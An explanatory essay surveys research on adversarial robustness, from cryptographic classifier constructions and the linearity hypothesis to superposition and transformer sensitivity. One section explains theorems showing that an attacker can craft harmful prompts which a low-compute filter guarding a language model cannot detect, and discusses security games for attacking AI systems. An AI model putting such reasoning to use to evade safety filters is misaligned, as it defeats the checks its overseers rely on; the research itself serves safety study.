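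So far the task is hard even without an attacker. The last step adds to each string one bit that reveals the label. A learner can now classify ordinary inputs perfectly by reading that bit. If an attacker overwrites the bit, the learner faces the original problem again and does little better than chance.

Degwekar and colleagues found that the classifier in this construction is efficient only against a small, fixed number of changes. It can use the primes to recognise an intact output but not a damaged one, so it has to try undoing every possible set of changes. For ten changes to a 1,000-bit string, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets to try.

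Their own construction avoids this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a string so that a decoder can restore it after limited damage. It also uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key k. One output bit of AES would be a practical candidate. For a random x, the two classes are:

- class 0: (0, Encode(x, F_k(x)))
- class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)))

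The first bit again reveals the label, and the attacker again overwrites it. Someone who knows k can decode the rest, recompute F_k(x) and recover the label, even if the attacker has changed up to an eighth of the bits. A learner without k would have to predict F_k(x) for values of x it has never seen. If F_k came from AES, a learner that did this would have broken AES. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography needs at least this assumption.

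Another of their tasks bears on whether vulnerability comes from a lack of nonlinearity. One class is the codewords of a random linear code, and the other is the same codewords with every bit flipped. On ordinary inputs, a well-chosen XOR of bits separates the classes, so an affine function is enough. Once an attacker flips random bits, separating them becomes the problem of learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard. A hidden trapdoor still allows an efficient robust classifier if the number of flips stays around the square root of the string's length, but learners can't find this classifier without solving that problem.

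### Could image classification be like this?

Researchers have now found artificial tasks that fit every explanation on the extended list except the hopeful one, that the right algorithm is yet to be discovered. But all of the tasks above share an odd structure, in which the easy clue is one fragile bit and cryptography hides the robust clue. On a stop sign, by contrast, the robust clue is the shape and lettering, which any driver can read.

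Degwekar and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, then one can build a one-way function from the task. In the proof, the attacker can alter examples from both classes. The altered classes still differ, since the robust classifier can tell them apart, but no efficient learner can. Cryptographers already knew how to build a one-way function from two collections of examples like these. If the task also has certain natural properties, it gives a weak form of public-key encryption.

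"Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results" shows that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is computationally hard, the task can be used to build cryptographic primitives such as one-way functions. The paper calls this a win-win result because we get either robust classifiers or new cryptography. It would be very surprising, according to the paper, if classifying photographs yielded a cryptosystem. Its optimistic reading is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers haven't discovered that algorithm yet.

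I treat this as suggestive, because the theorem counts a task as hard only if a single efficient attacker can defeat every classifier that anyone can efficiently learn. Image classification might be hard in a weaker sense, with a different attack for each classifier, and then it would yield no cryptography. An "efficient" algorithm might also need far more computing power than anyone has.

### A classifier that only an unlimited attacker can fool

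Computational hardness protects a defender only if an attack requires solving a hard problem, and some attacks don't. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) studies inputs with n independent coordinates, such as strings of random bits. If a classifier gets some fixed share of these inputs wrong, an efficient attack can find adversarial inputs by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n. This is true of every classifier, so building cryptography into one cannot prevent the attack.

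Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, showed that the answer is different for inputs with more structure. They define security through a game, as cryptographers do:

1. The defender trains a classifier h.
2. The defender draws a new input x with label y, and shows both to the attacker.
3. The attacker can query h and draw more examples, and then returns an altered input x′.
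4. The attacker wins if x′ differs from x in at most b places and h gives it a wrong label. The classifier can also answer "tampered", and then the attacker loses.

If the classifier answers "tampered" to an unaltered input, that counts as an error, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

The construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private signing key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message. The sizes below are illustrative.

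1. Start with any classifier h, however vulnerable. Suppose it gets 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, but changing 20 bits can make it fail on 90% of them.
2. For each input x, generate a new pair of keys and sign x. The signature has 512 bits.
3. Encode the verification key as 10,000 bits, using a code that can correct any 1,000 errors.
4. Attach the signature and the encoded key to x, and throw away the signing key. The combined string is an input for the new task, with the same label as before.
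5. The new classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. It answers h(x) if the signature is valid and "tampered" if not.

Suppose the attacker can change up to 1,000 bits, on an input that h classifies correctly. There are three things to try:

- Changing only the signature leaves x as it was, so the classifier gives the correct label or answers "tampered".
- Changing x requires a valid signature for the new x, which the attacker can't forge.
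- Substituting a verification key whose signing key the attacker knows would take more than 1,000 changes. With fewer, the decoder restores the original key.

An efficient attacker therefore wins on the 2% of inputs that h already gets wrong, plus a negligible share where it forges a signature by luck. An attacker with unlimited computing power can try all 2^512 signatures. It needs at most 20 changes to x and 512 to the signature, so it wins on 90% of inputs.

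The classifier contains no secrets, so publishing it would not help an attacker. This improves on mixing inputs with a cipher inside the network, where anyone with the weights also has the key. The signature stops attackers from reaching the weak points of h, but h itself is as vulnerable as before.

Some systems can't answer "tampered". A car, for example, has to do something when it reads a traffic sign. Garg and colleagues' second construction always gives a label, which is 1 if the input contains a valid signature and 0 otherwise. Each input has many copies of the signature so that an attacker can't damage them all. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, while attackers with unlimited computing power succeed half the time. However, this classifier only recognises signatures, whereas the first construction works with any existing task.

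They also proved that computational robustness needs some kind of hardness assumption. A proposed adversarial input is easy to check by counting the changes and running h. If every problem with easily checked answers were also easy to solve (P = NP), efficient attackers could therefore find any adversarial input that exists. The theorem also shows that if inputs can be sampled efficiently, any substantial gap between computationally limited and unlimited attackers yields problems that are hard on average, not only in rare cases.

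### Why this does not protect photographs or prompts

The construction needs an honest party to sign the input before the attacker touches it. A camera could sign its photographs, but if someone has already put stickers on a stop sign, the camera would sign an adversarial image. With a chatbot, the attacker usually writes the prompt, so there is no honest original to sign. Signatures can still help a practical defence when a trusted party writes part of the input, such as the developer's instructions.

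Signatures also protect exact bits rather than meaning. If someone crops a photograph or corrects a typo in a prompt, the signature no longer matches and the classifier outputs "tampered". This counts as a success for the defender in the game, but most users would consider it a failure because they want a classifier that still gives the right answer after harmless changes.

Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification allow computational robustness. They are hopeful because the number of possible changes to an input is exponentially large. But a large search space doesn't make a search hard if the attacker can tell which changes are helping. An attacker can learn this from an image classifier's gradients, or even from its answers to a few hundred queries, whereas a failed forgery doesn't reveal how to improve it.

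### Filters that are cheaper than the model

Developers often guard a large language model with a smaller filter that takes less computing power to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on this approach in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Here cryptographic hardness helps the attacker, because the filter has too little computing power to solve the hard problem.

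The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a chosen number of steps, t, to solve, and extra processors don't speed up the solving much. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed one in 1996. The solver squares a number t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved this, but decades of experience suggest that ordinary computers have no faster way, though a large quantum computer would break the puzzle.

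If the assumption holds and ordinary prompts are varied enough, there are models that no filter can protect if it runs much faster than the model. An attacker can efficiently write harmful prompts for such a model that no filter this fast can tell from ordinary ones, so the filter must either let harmful prompts through or block ordinary ones too.

"Much faster" is a strong condition. The formal theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were ½ and the model could spend 10^12 steps, the filter would be limited to roughly a million steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing power.

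The theorem also doesn't show that any existing model is impossible to filter. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. The theorem seems most relevant to someone who gets a model from an untrusted supplier and wants a guarantee from a low-compute filter alone.

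A filter as powerful as the model could still work. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it instead of the model, but a system might be good at judging prompts without being good at answering them, and a developer might accept double the cost for dangerous topics. Some versions of their theorem apply to any efficient filter, even one stronger than the model, but these assume that the model holds a secret key and cooperates with the attacker. None of these theorems rules out safeguards that use the model's weights or internal activations, and the paper concludes that safety requires access to them.

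Another option is to filter outputs, since harmful text in an answer may be recognisable even when the harmful prompt was missed. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, but the proof defines harm so that no efficient filter can detect it. They point out that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

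The theorem also does not estimate how many real attacks a filter would stop. A filter that blocked 99% of them would be useful even if some harmful prompts were sure to get through, and only testing can show how well deployed filters do.

### Security games for AI

In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) try to define AI safety and security as precisely as cryptographers define the security of encryption. They describe an AI system as a training procedure plus an inference procedure, which turns a prompt and its context into a result. A yes-or-no test, φ, determines whether the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless.

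They then define two games. In the completeness game, a program that hasn't seen the trained model chooses the prompt. The system is p-complete if its result passes φ with probability at least p, whichever efficient program makes the choice. In the security game, an attacker tries to make the result fail φ. Depending on the version, the attacker may see the model, query it, alter its training data or add text to the context. The attacker's advantage is

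Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

For example, if p is 0.97 and an attacker wins 40% of the time, the advantage is 0.37. A secure system keeps the advantage below some small number against every efficient attacker.

The main positive theorem is that if a model is secure for usefulness and an output filter is secure for judging harm, then the combination is secure for both. In the completeness game, the combined system's failure rate is at most the sum of the model's and the filter's. For example, a model that succeeds 99% of the time and a filter that succeeds 98% of the time give a system that succeeds at least 97% of the time.

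Villa and colleagues address an apparent conflict between this result and the output-filter theorem of Ball and colleagues. They explain that the theorem's proof changes both the model and the definition of harm so that the two share a hidden channel the filter can't read. They argue that such a system already fails the completeness requirement, but they accept that a good filter may need about as much computing power as the model.

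A security proof for a real chatbot would need several things this framework doesn't provide, including a usable version of φ, which Villa and colleagues say nobody can implement. In the game Garg and colleagues define, the defender knows the correct label, so anyone can check whether an attacker has won. There is no comparable way to check whether a chatbot's answer is harmless. Human reviewers or another model could replace φ, but then the proof would only be about what those judges accept.

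The proof would also need components known to be secure, because the theorem about combining them assumes they are. Cryptographers often justify such an assumption with a reduction, which shows that any successful attacker could also solve a well-studied hard problem. Garg and colleagues show that anyone who can fool their classifier could also forge a signature, but neither paper has a reduction for an ordinary trained network. AES has no such reduction either, but it has a long record of failed attacks, which chatbots lack.

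Finally, the proof would need some randomness that the attacker can't anticipate. If a fixed model has an adversarial prompt, some short program prints it, even if nobody knows which program that is. That program is an efficient attacker that succeeds, so no proof can rule out all of them. Fixed hash functions have the same problem with collisions, and theorists avoid it by choosing the function at random from a large family. Garg and colleagues choose the input and its keys at random. In the games of Villa and colleagues, the attacker writes the whole prompt, and most of the randomness comes from training.

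Suppose one prompt defeats 90% of retrained versions of a model. A program in the completeness game could print that prompt, so p is at most 0.1. An attacker who wins 95% of the time then has an advantage of only 0.05, and the system looks fairly secure. A low advantage is therefore weak evidence of security unless p is high.

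## Experiments on the linearity hypothesis

These theorems show when a robust classifier can exist and when someone can find it, but they don't explain why networks trained on ordinary photographs are so fragile. An early guess was that the networks are too nonlinear. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial inputs are so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but that one lies near almost every image, just as there are rational numbers near every real number.

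*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative, and gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. Its error rate is zero because a number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, but there are mistakes arbitrarily close to every input. Szegedy and colleagues thought that deep networks could have such errors because they are so nonlinear.

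A year later, Szegedy co-authored a paper with the opposite explanation, the linearity hypothesis. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly and have a great many inputs.

### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total, called the score, with a threshold. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the small contributions push the score the same way. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score moves by

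ε × m × n.

For an image of 784 pixels and an average absolute weight of 0.05, an attacker who changes every pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves a linear model's score by 3.92. If the direction were chosen at random for each pixel, most of the contributions would cancel. The score would then typically move by 0.1 × 0.05 × √784, or 0.14, if the weights are all about the same size. An image whose score is 3 above the threshold would therefore change class under the worst-case change, but random changes would have to move the score about 21 times as far as they typically do.

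The ratio between the two is √n, which is 28 here and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. This explains why a classifier can cope well with random noise and still be easy to attack. It also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence, since most random noise barely changes the score.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks by using the gradient in place of the weights:

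x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x))

Here J is the loss, ∇J(x) lists how much the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. This attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient calculation. For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, no other change of the same size raises the loss more. One such classifier, which told handwritten 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on attacked images.

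They also tested the attack on all ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a step of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because the images are almost purely black and white.

| Model | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (linear scores) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
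| Maxout network (piecewise linear) | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial-basis network (strongly nonlinear) | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A radial-basis unit responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern, so the model's confidence falls as an image moves away from all the stored patterns. The model still got more than half of the attacked images wrong, but it had little confidence in those mistakes, compared with 60.6% confidence on ordinary images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with these units, but every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to attack, which is close to the contrast Pope draws between training a network and designing a cipher.

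The paper's main evidence for the hypothesis was that such a crude attack works at all. It also found that as an image moves further in the attack direction, the wrong answer persists over a broad range, which doesn't fit the idea that adversarial inputs lie in tiny scattered pockets. Adversarial inputs also often work on several models. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both got an attacked image wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, as one would expect if the network had learned something similar to the linear classifier.

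Adversarial training cut the maxout network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training the same kind of network with random noise of the same maximum size made almost no difference, leaving the error rate under attack at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin objected to the argument about adding up small changes because, although an attack moves the score further when there are more pixels, the scores of ordinary images also grow, so the ratio between the two needn't change. They tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one fail on 99% of the images took a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

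I think this objection is right about the size of the attack. But the gap between worst-case changes and random noise does grow with the number of pixels. So having many pixels explains why a fragile classifier seems fine in ordinary use, but not why it is fragile.

They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no such weakness. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half almost no weight and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, and by then a person couldn't tell the class either. This classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so being linear and having many inputs aren't enough to cause adversarial inputs.

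The same task can also produce a linear classifier that is fragile. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the training images with noise, which has no correct label to learn. With regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every training example exactly, the classifier hardly changed. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise image by tilting its boundary until its weights pointed 87 degrees away from the difference between the two classes' average images. Faint, noise-like changes to an image could then fool it.

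They call this boundary tilting. It happens because images vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the spread is a thousand times larger in one direction than in another. By their formula, turning the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the narrow direction changes the label of only 0.2% of images, so accuracy on a test set would hardly change. But a typical image is now about six times closer to the boundary, and the shortest path across it runs in a direction in which real images barely differ.

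On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4 to 83 degrees. Rescaling the data so that it varied equally in every direction had an even stronger effect. The resulting classifier got only 1.5% of test images wrong, but a change with a total length of around 10^−18 could reverse its answer. (At that point random noise could reverse it too.)

Linear classifiers can be as robust as the task allows or very fragile. Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable through a nonlinear version of boundary tilting. But their experiments used only linear models, and they noted that regularisation stops working when it isn't applied directly to pixel values.

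### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is exactly affine within each region where no neuron's input crosses zero. The simplest version of the linearity hypothesis says that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same region, or in regions with similar gradients. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method for checking this exactly by following the straight line from one image to the other.

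The paper explains the method with a toy two-neuron network that takes a loan applicant's age and income. Along the line from age 20 and an income of $30,000 to age 30 and an income of $50,000, the first neuron's input rises from −1 to 2, so it crosses zero a third of the way along. The second neuron's input falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero two thirds of the way along. The network is therefore affine on each of three pieces of the line. In general, an input that goes from q to r crosses zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. For a deeper network, the program repeats this calculation for the next layer within each piece, which works because everything up to that layer is affine there.

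Sotoudeh and Thakur then counted the pieces per unit of distance along two equally long lines from each image. One ran to a version of the image that the fast gradient sign method had pushed into another class, and the other ran in a random direction. In an ordinarily trained network, the adversarial line crossed many pieces, typically 1.36 times as many per unit of distance as the random line, although for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more than the random line did.

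The number of pieces alone could be misleading, because the gradient might change only slightly from one piece to the next. So they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the adversarial line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. The gradient at the image therefore poorly describes what the network does on the way to the adversarial input.

This refutes the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not a weaker one. The gradient can vary greatly from piece to piece and still point, on balance, in a direction that raises the loss. Many small contributions would then add up, and the one-step attack would still work.

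A comparison of attacks also suggests that ordinary networks are far from linear. If the loss were linear, an attacker would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient after each small step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, compared one-step and 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing each colour value by at most 4 levels out of 255. An ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under the one-step attack and 0.2% under the 20-step attack. After extra training on adversarial inputs, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the more robust network also behaved more linearly.

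### Making networks more linear

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured linearity through the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes as the image changes. They found that adversarial training sharply reduces this curvature.

A simple model shows why curvature matters. Let g be the size of the gradient, c the increase in loss needed for a mistake, and ν the curvature. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the shortest change that causes a mistake has length

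r = (g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With g and c both equal to 1, r approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches 0, and falls to 0.5 when ν is 4 and to 0.25 when ν is 24. The loss initially rises at the same rate in each case, but with more curvature it soon rises faster, so a smaller perturbation causes a mistake.

Low curvature might still have been a side effect of adversarial training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left out the adversarial inputs and instead added a penalty for changes in the gradient over a short distance. These are the results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255:

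| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Curvature penalty | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |

The curvature penalty gave most of the benefit of adversarial training and reduced ordinary accuracy by a similar amount. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the experiment changed the curvature and robustness increased as a result.

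Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised nonlinearity even more directly. They defined

γ = max over allowed δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where ℓ is the loss and δ is the change to the image. This is the largest error that one would make by treating the loss as linear near x. They trained a network to keep γ small on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It got 47% of test images right when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4 levels out of 255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It was also better on ordinary images, at 72.7% against 69.2%, and took seven hours to train instead of 36. At 16 levels, neither method reached 8%.

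### Why linearity can look like both cause and cure

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, whereas these later experiments used it as a remedy. The apparent contradiction arises partly because the original argument is about a linear score, while the penalties apply to a nonlinear loss.

A loss that is nearly linear around a correctly classified image must also be nearly flat. The usual loss can't fall below zero. If it rose steeply in one direction and were linear, it would fall just as steeply in the opposite direction and soon become negative. More exactly, the predicted change δ·∇ℓ(x) can be at most ℓ(x) + γ for any allowed δ. Adding this to the definition of γ gives

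ℓ(x + δ) ≤ 2ℓ(x) + 2γ.

For example, if the loss is 0.1 and γ is 0.05, no allowed change can raise the loss above 0.3. With the usual loss, a classifier is always right when the loss is below about 0.69, so the image is safe. Qin and colleagues proved related bounds and confirmed in experiments that penalising γ alone improves robustness, although on ImageNet a further penalty on the slope helped.

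A linear score does not protect a linear classifier in this way. The classifier's loss is almost flat for images that it classifies confidently, but curves upwards as they approach the decision boundary. If a small change can move a confidently classified image to the boundary, γ is large even though the score is linear.

This doesn't explain everything, because Sotoudeh and Thakur studied network outputs rather than losses. They found that robustly trained networks had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. They couldn't tell whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, or whether robust training produces both the robustness and the smaller number of pieces.

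### Gradient masking

Adding nonlinearity can make a network look robust when it isn't, because it can mask the gradients just as a cipher inside a classifier does. As an extreme example, suppose each pixel is rounded to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, but an attacker can still push pixels from one level to the next.

Networks can also learn to mask their gradients. Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks with different numbers of steps. Training with one or two steps produced a jagged loss, with γ around 10, which stopped weak attacks from finding adversarial inputs, but accuracy under the strongest attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under the strongest attack was about 46%.

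Researchers can detect masking by running stronger attacks and gradient-free attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both on a larger network trained with their curvature penalty. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did no better. The radial-basis result of Goodfellow and colleagues is less certain, because they used only a one-step attack, which is weakest against strongly curved models.

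A cipher also gives an attacker no useful gradients. This is a real strength in a cipher because nobody knows a better way to look for the key, whereas someone attacking a classifier without useful gradients can still use queries or a substitute model.

### Few changed pixels and shared directions

Cryptographers have offered another explanation for adversarial examples, based on the number of pixels an attacker changes rather than the size of each change. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), whose authors include the cryptographers Adi Shamir and Orr Dunkelman, proves that under fairly mild conditions, an attacker can make a ReLU network misclassify any input by changing only a few of its numbers. In a talk on the result, *A Simple Explanation for the Mysterious Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir presents such inputs as a natural consequence of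 geometry when distance is measured by the number of coordinates changed. The individual changes may be large, so the attack is closer to putting stickers on a stop sign than to adding invisible noise.

A more recent explanation builds on the idea, which many researchers think is right, that networks represent concepts, or features, as directions in their activations. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, so they rarely interfere much.

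An attacker can make overlapping features interfere. Suppose 200 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1. The target then appears to rise by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, although nothing in the image supports the increase. The arithmetic is the same as in the original linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition.

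Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18, an image classifier, where nobody can measure superposition directly. They instead trained sparse autoencoders, which try to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the classifier, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. That seems plausible, but the autoencoders might also work better if adversarial training made the activations less varied. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness.

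*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of the linearity hypothesis. Each artificial input contains some evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so it can be recomputed after any attack. The network has two linear layers with nothing nonlinear between them, so its scores are exactly linear. When the middle layer had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempted attacks all failed, at every size tested. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps. With six classes and two numbers in the middle layer, the average cosine similarity between the attacks and the predicted directions was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

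Superposition also helps explain why an attack on one model often works on another. When the training data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred between them, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

The evidence from realistic image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 and checked how well overlaps in the last layer predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. With a bottleneck of two numbers before the last layer, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's ordinary accuracy was just 58.7%. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strong regularisation could raise the correlation to 0.79 without a built-in bottleneck. These correlations describe the pattern of an attack but don't measure how small an attack can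 be. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

### Does low nonlinearity predict vulnerability?

Linearity does not by itself make real-valued networks fragile. Exactly linear classifiers can be robust or extremely fragile, and penalties that make a network's loss more linear tend to make the network more robust. The linearity hypothesis holds up only as an explanation of how small changes to the input add up and why random noise doesn't have the same effect.

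None of these experiments measured nonlinearity in the cipher sense, which is defined for functions of bits and would require checking far too many inputs. The earlier comparison of 101-bit functions suggests that it wouldn't be a good predictor either, since parity is affine and fragile, while majority is highly nonlinear and fairly stable.

Majority is also a linear classifier, since it adds up the bits and compares the total with a threshold. It is linear in Goodfellow and colleagues' sense but strongly nonlinear in the sense cipher designers use. A developer who added S-box-like steps to a network because it seemed "too linear" would be confusing the two meanings, and would probably mask the network's gradients without making it robust.

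## How small input changes spread through trained language models

A cipher's diffusion spreads any small input change over the whole output. Two lines of research seem to disagree about whether transformers behave like this. One finds that transformers are biased toward functions whose output rarely changes when one input symbol does. The other, mostly from 2026, reports that rounding errors grow through a model's layers and that generated texts diverge after a tiny change.

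### A preference for low sensitivity

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. They gave both kinds random weights, fed them strings of bits, and estimated their sensitivity, which is how often flipping one bit changes the yes-or-no output. For a Boolean function picked at random, the output changes about half the time. When the weights came from a wide range, most of the transformers had very low sensitivity, and the LSTMs had higher sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that engineers use in practice, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

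Transformers' bias towards less sensitive functions persisted after training. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to memorise 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels, so nothing in the data favoured a simple rule. Both fitted every label, but the transformers learned functions that were much less sensitive to input changes. This bias helps when the true rule is simple. On tasks where only a few bits matter, transformers classified new strings almost perfectly even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and did badly on new strings.

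### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is the extreme case of a sensitive function because flipping any bit changes it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, traced transformers' difficulty with such functions to attention. An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of information from many positions. If 100 bits are written as +1 and −1 and weighted equally, flipping one bit moves the average by only 0.02 but reverses the parity.

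A transformer can magnify a small difference in activations through layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.01, this step multiplies every difference by 100. But it also magnifies differences caused by small errors in the weights, so the model computes parity (whether the input has an odd or even number of 1s) only if its weights are almost exactly right.

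Hahn and Rofin proved a version of this for long inputs. Nudge all the weights slightly in a random direction, and let S be the average squared change in the output, where the two possible answers are +1 and −1. For a wide enough model that computes a function f of n bits, S is at least about

AS(f)/n,

where AS is the average sensitivity. This holds however small the nudge is, as long as the inputs are long enough. For parity the bound is 1, which is as bad as if the nudged model always output 0, halfway between the two answers. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only like √n, the bound shrinks towards zero.

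Parity therefore sits in a very steep, narrow dip in the loss that is hard to find by gradient descent. The same bound applies to diffusion. A yes-or-no function that meets the strict avalanche criterion has average sensitivity n/2, so its bound is 1/2. Training a transformer to have cipher-like diffusion in a single pass would be hard for much the same reason as training it on parity.

Hahn and Rofin's experiments fit the theorem. They trained transformers to compute the parity, majority, first bit and mean of strings of 4 to 30 bits. The loss minima for parity got sharper as the strings got longer. Those for the other three functions were orders of magnitude less sharp and changed little with length. In the runs that learned parity on 25 bits, the loss fell suddenly to zero just as the sharpness rose steeply.

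### Parity one step at a time

Transformers learn parity far more easily if they write down intermediate results. The model goes through the string and computes

t_i = x_i ⊕ t_{i−1},

so each step depends on only two bits. With this method, Hahn and Rofin found little steepness even for strings of around 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from learning theory. Its upper bound on the error for parity grows exponentially with the string's length if the model answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out the steps.

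The last t_i still depends on every input bit, so a chain of insensitive steps can produce a maximally sensitive result, much as a cipher gets its diffusion from rounds that each mix only a little. Training can therefore give a transformer high sensitivity if it has enough steps. Researchers have also set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes parity, but a small change to one of its parameters greatly increases the loss.

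### How far the proofs reach

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a stronger result about transformers with random weights. For almost every choice of weights, once the inputs are long enough, there are some inputs for which no single flip changes the answer. With N bits, L layers and activations of width D, the number of such inputs is at least

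N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5).

The proof works by showing that layer normalisation strongly magnifies differences only in tiny regions of the space of possible weights. The result doesn't just reflect most functions being insensitive, since a random Boolean function has an input of this kind only about 63% of the time.

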